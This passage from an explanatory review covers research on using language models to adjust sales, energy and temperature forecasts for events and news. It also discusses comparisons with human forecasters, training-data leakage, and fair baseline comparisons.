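Across seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales, the mean absolute error of Kwon and colleagues' method was on average 6.5 per cent lower than the strongest rival's. Many explanations can fit a single forecast error. If sales exceed the baseline forecast on a rainy day with a promotion, the promotion may have worked unusually well or the rain may have done less harm than expected. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a successful adjustment doesn't prove its labels are right. A forecaster also can't tell from a memory that keeps only successful adjustments how often similar ones would have failed, and needs to know this to decide how far to shrink the next one.

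### Letting a sales model learn the size

*EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The model reads the company's records of campaigns, holidays and seller incentives and writes a short summary for each future date, but it does not propose any numbers. A neural network learns from past sales and summaries how much each kind of event matters. Its forecast is a weighted sum of a trend part and an event part.

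EventCast was tested on e-commerce sales in 160 regions of four countries between January and August 2025, forecasting one to four days ahead. The table gives the MAE in event periods, on a standardised scale, for EventCast and three rival models. Each model ran both with and without the summaries.

| Model | 1 day ahead, without | 1 day ahead, with | 4 days ahead, without | 4 days ahead, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
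| EventCast | 1.55 | 0.67 | 3.63 | 0.62 |
| ChronosX | 1.12 | 0.86 | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| OneFitsAll | 1.10 | 1.20 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| iTransformer | 1.16 | 1.49 | 3.45 | 2.01 |

The summaries helped much more for forecasts four days ahead than one day ahead, probably because the latest sales often already show the start of an event that will continue the next day. They made two of the rival models less accurate at one day ahead, so a model also needs a suitable way to use the information. EventCast's MAE was 45 per cent lower than ChronosX's in event periods, but only 7 per cent lower over all days.

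All the models used the same summaries, so this comparison doesn't show that a language model is better than a hand-coded calendar of events. The design also needs past campaigns to learn the size of an effect. Hu and colleagues argue that the language model can interpret new combinations of events, but the network still has to estimate how large their effect will be.

### Weighting forecasts by their past errors

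Das, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, keep the numerical forecast and combine it with two forecasts from a language model that has a dated record of events. One of these sketches the overall shape of the coming period before filling in values, and the other concentrates on immediate news. The system first makes practice forecasts of earlier periods to see how accurate each source has been. For a single period, and with unrelated errors, the combination is

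forecast = (4a/A + b/B + c/C) / (4/A + 1/B + 1/C)

where a is the numerical forecast, b and c are the two text-based ones, and A, B and C are the variances of their past errors. The 4 is a fixed setting that gives the numerical forecast extra weight. Suppose the numerical forecast is 1,000 units with a typical error of 100, and the text-based forecasts are 800 and 700 with typical errors of 50 and 100. The weights are then 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the result is 878.

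With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, Nexus had a mean absolute error of 1.97°C when forecasting temperatures over the next 72 hours. Chronos-2, a foundation model without the event record, had an error of 2.66°C, and Gemini alone, with the event record, had an error of 3.07°C. Giving all three sources equal weight and skipping the practice forecasts produced an error of 2.06°C, so most of the improvement came from combining forecasts rather than calibrating them. For share prices, Nexus was only slightly more accurate than competing methods.

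A second test, closer to a planner's problem, used 245 cases, each with a written description of one shock. The histories were too short to estimate the weights, so Nexus averaged the two text-based forecasts. Its scaled error was 0.052, compared with 0.068 for Gemini alone, which also had the descriptions, and 0.193 for Chronos-2, which did not. A company facing its first strike would also be unable to estimate weights, because it would have no forecasts from earlier strikes.

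### Updating a forecast as news arrives

A language model that adjusts a forecast well once may still handle a stream of news badly. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, using 1,613 pairs of news items and yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Six small models gave one probability as of the day a question opened and another after seeing a later news item. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

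The models' changes were generally too small. The best model matched the human forecasters' direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 35 per cent of cases, about the same as random guessing among the three. When the researchers asked directly for the direction instead of comparing two probabilities, the best result rose to 49 per cent.

Giving the models all the news since the question opened did not consistently help. Agreement fell from 35 to 32 per cent and from 34 to 30 per cent for the two larger models, and barely changed for the smallest. The models often treated a large number of articles as evidence that the human forecast had moved when it had stayed the same.

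The test put the models at a disadvantage in two ways. They gave their probabilities on a ten-point scale, so they could not reproduce a human shift from 60 to 63 per cent. The human shift also reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, and a single news item might explain very little of it. The second disadvantage doesn't explain the models' poor results when they were given all the news, however. The results may not apply to leading systems, which have far more parameters than the 1.5 to 8 billion in these models.

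Selecting the news may work better than accumulating it. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, measure an article's value by shortening it a lot, then only a little, and comparing the forecast errors:

value = (RMSE when shortened a lot − RMSE when shortened a little) / RMSE with no news

If the three RMSEs are 9.5, 9.0 and 10, the value is 0.05. A second model learns to predict the rescaled values for new articles, and the system keeps more text from articles with higher predicted values. Liu and colleagues report better forecasts than strong competing methods in finance, energy, traffic and bitcoin.

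### Comparisons with people

The closest comparison with human adjusters is *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, August 2023), in which 123 graduate business students and five chatbots forecast the next period's sales of 24 products from an Australian food manufacturer. Both groups had past sales, a statistical forecast, and information on promotions and competitors' activity.

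ChatGPT-4's percentage error was 0.7 points higher than the students', after allowing for differences in sales volume. The gap was 2.7 points for Bing, 4.9 for Bard, 9.2 for Llama 2 and 14.8 for ChatGPT-3.5, and only the last two gaps were statistically significant. The five chatbots, all now long out of date, made at most 24 forecasts each, so ChatGPT-4's true error could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to 6 points higher than the students'. Promotions raised the error by 3.3 points for the students, about the same for ChatGPT-4, and about 30 points for ChatGPT-3.5.

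More recent studies compare language models with people on related tasks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, at estimating the probability of events. A planner could use such a system to estimate how likely a strike is, but would still need to know how many sales would be lost. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), language models identified implausible forecasts from charts almost as well as human experts. They were good at spotting a wrong level or trend but often missed a seasonal cycle of the wrong length. Such models could help a company decide which forecasts to review.

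In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved on a language model's advice by changing the quantities it recommended ordering. For example, when orders never arrived, the model sometimes failed to notice and order more, so people added the missing amount.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that a language model can also overreact to its last error. In a stock-ordering game, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the latest demand in 82.5 per cent of rounds after the smallest errors and in every round after the largest. People in an experiment published in 2000 left their order unchanged more than 60 per cent of the time, even after large errors. In the classic version of this game, each round's demand is drawn independently from a known range, so the latest demand does not help predict the next.

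None of these studies gave working planners and a current language model the same baseline and the same dated event.

### Models that already know the outcome

A researcher might ask a language model to adjust a sales forecast from February 2020 for news of a virus in China. If the model's training text runs to 2025, it includes accounts of the lockdowns that followed, so an excellent adjustment would be weak evidence of how well the model would handle the next pandemic. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't remove what it has learned. Search tools can cause the same problem if they return pages written after the event.

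The safest remedy is to test a model on events after its training cutoff. For the temperature, electricity and market tests, Das and colleagues used data from after September 2025 and left out newer language models whose training overlapped that period. They warn that their test on health and sales data used series from before the training cutoff. Private data also offer some protection, because daily ticket sales for one Trip.com route are unlikely to be in a language model's training data, although text about Spring Festival will be.

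Yuan and colleagues did not know exactly when their models' training had ended, so they used only questions posted after October 2023. They argue that comparing each model's forecasts before and after the news largely cancels out the effect of what it already knew. But prior knowledge could make a model look unresponsive. If it already gives an event a 90 per cent chance because it has read about the outcome, it has little room to raise its forecast when the news arrives.

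### Baselines without the event

A language model given information about a promotion should forecast more accurately than a baseline without it. To show that the model estimates the promotion's effect well, researchers need to compare it with a baseline that has the same information. The next table shows how much each system reduced the error relative to each kind of baseline.

| Test | Reduction against a rival without event information, per cent | Reduction against a rival with event information, per cent |
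|---|---|---|
| Trip.com, Spring Festival | 88 (TimesFM) | 80 (Prophet) |
| Hu and colleagues, event periods | 67 (best model using past sales only) | 45 (ChronosX) |
| Das and colleagues, single shocks | 73 (Chronos-2) | 24 (Gemini alone) |

The advantage is smaller against the informed baseline in all three tests. Even the figure in the second column may overstate the Trip.com system's advantage, because Prophet applied a fairly uniform holiday effect and could not reproduce the previous year's day-by-day pattern. Kwon and colleagues gave Chronos-2 only past values of the series, so part of their system's gain over it may come from extra information on weather and promotions.

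In *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by giving Chronos-2 the same numerical information as their language model. The language model still had a lower MAE on all eight datasets, by 10 per cent for retail sales and 37 per cent for wind power. However, they had trained it on other samples from those datasets, whereas Chronos-2 is a general model. The datasets are also public and mostly several years old, so the underlying language model's training data may have included some of them.

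Gao and colleagues also tested whether the language model could leave a good baseline alone. It had to choose whether to keep, revise or replace the baseline. When four other language models found no evidence of an outside influence, the tested model kept the baseline 79 per cent of the time. Sroginis's students, by contrast, changed most of the forecasts that already included the promotion. When the evidence affected only part of the forecast period, the language model partly revised the baseline in 66 per cent of cases.
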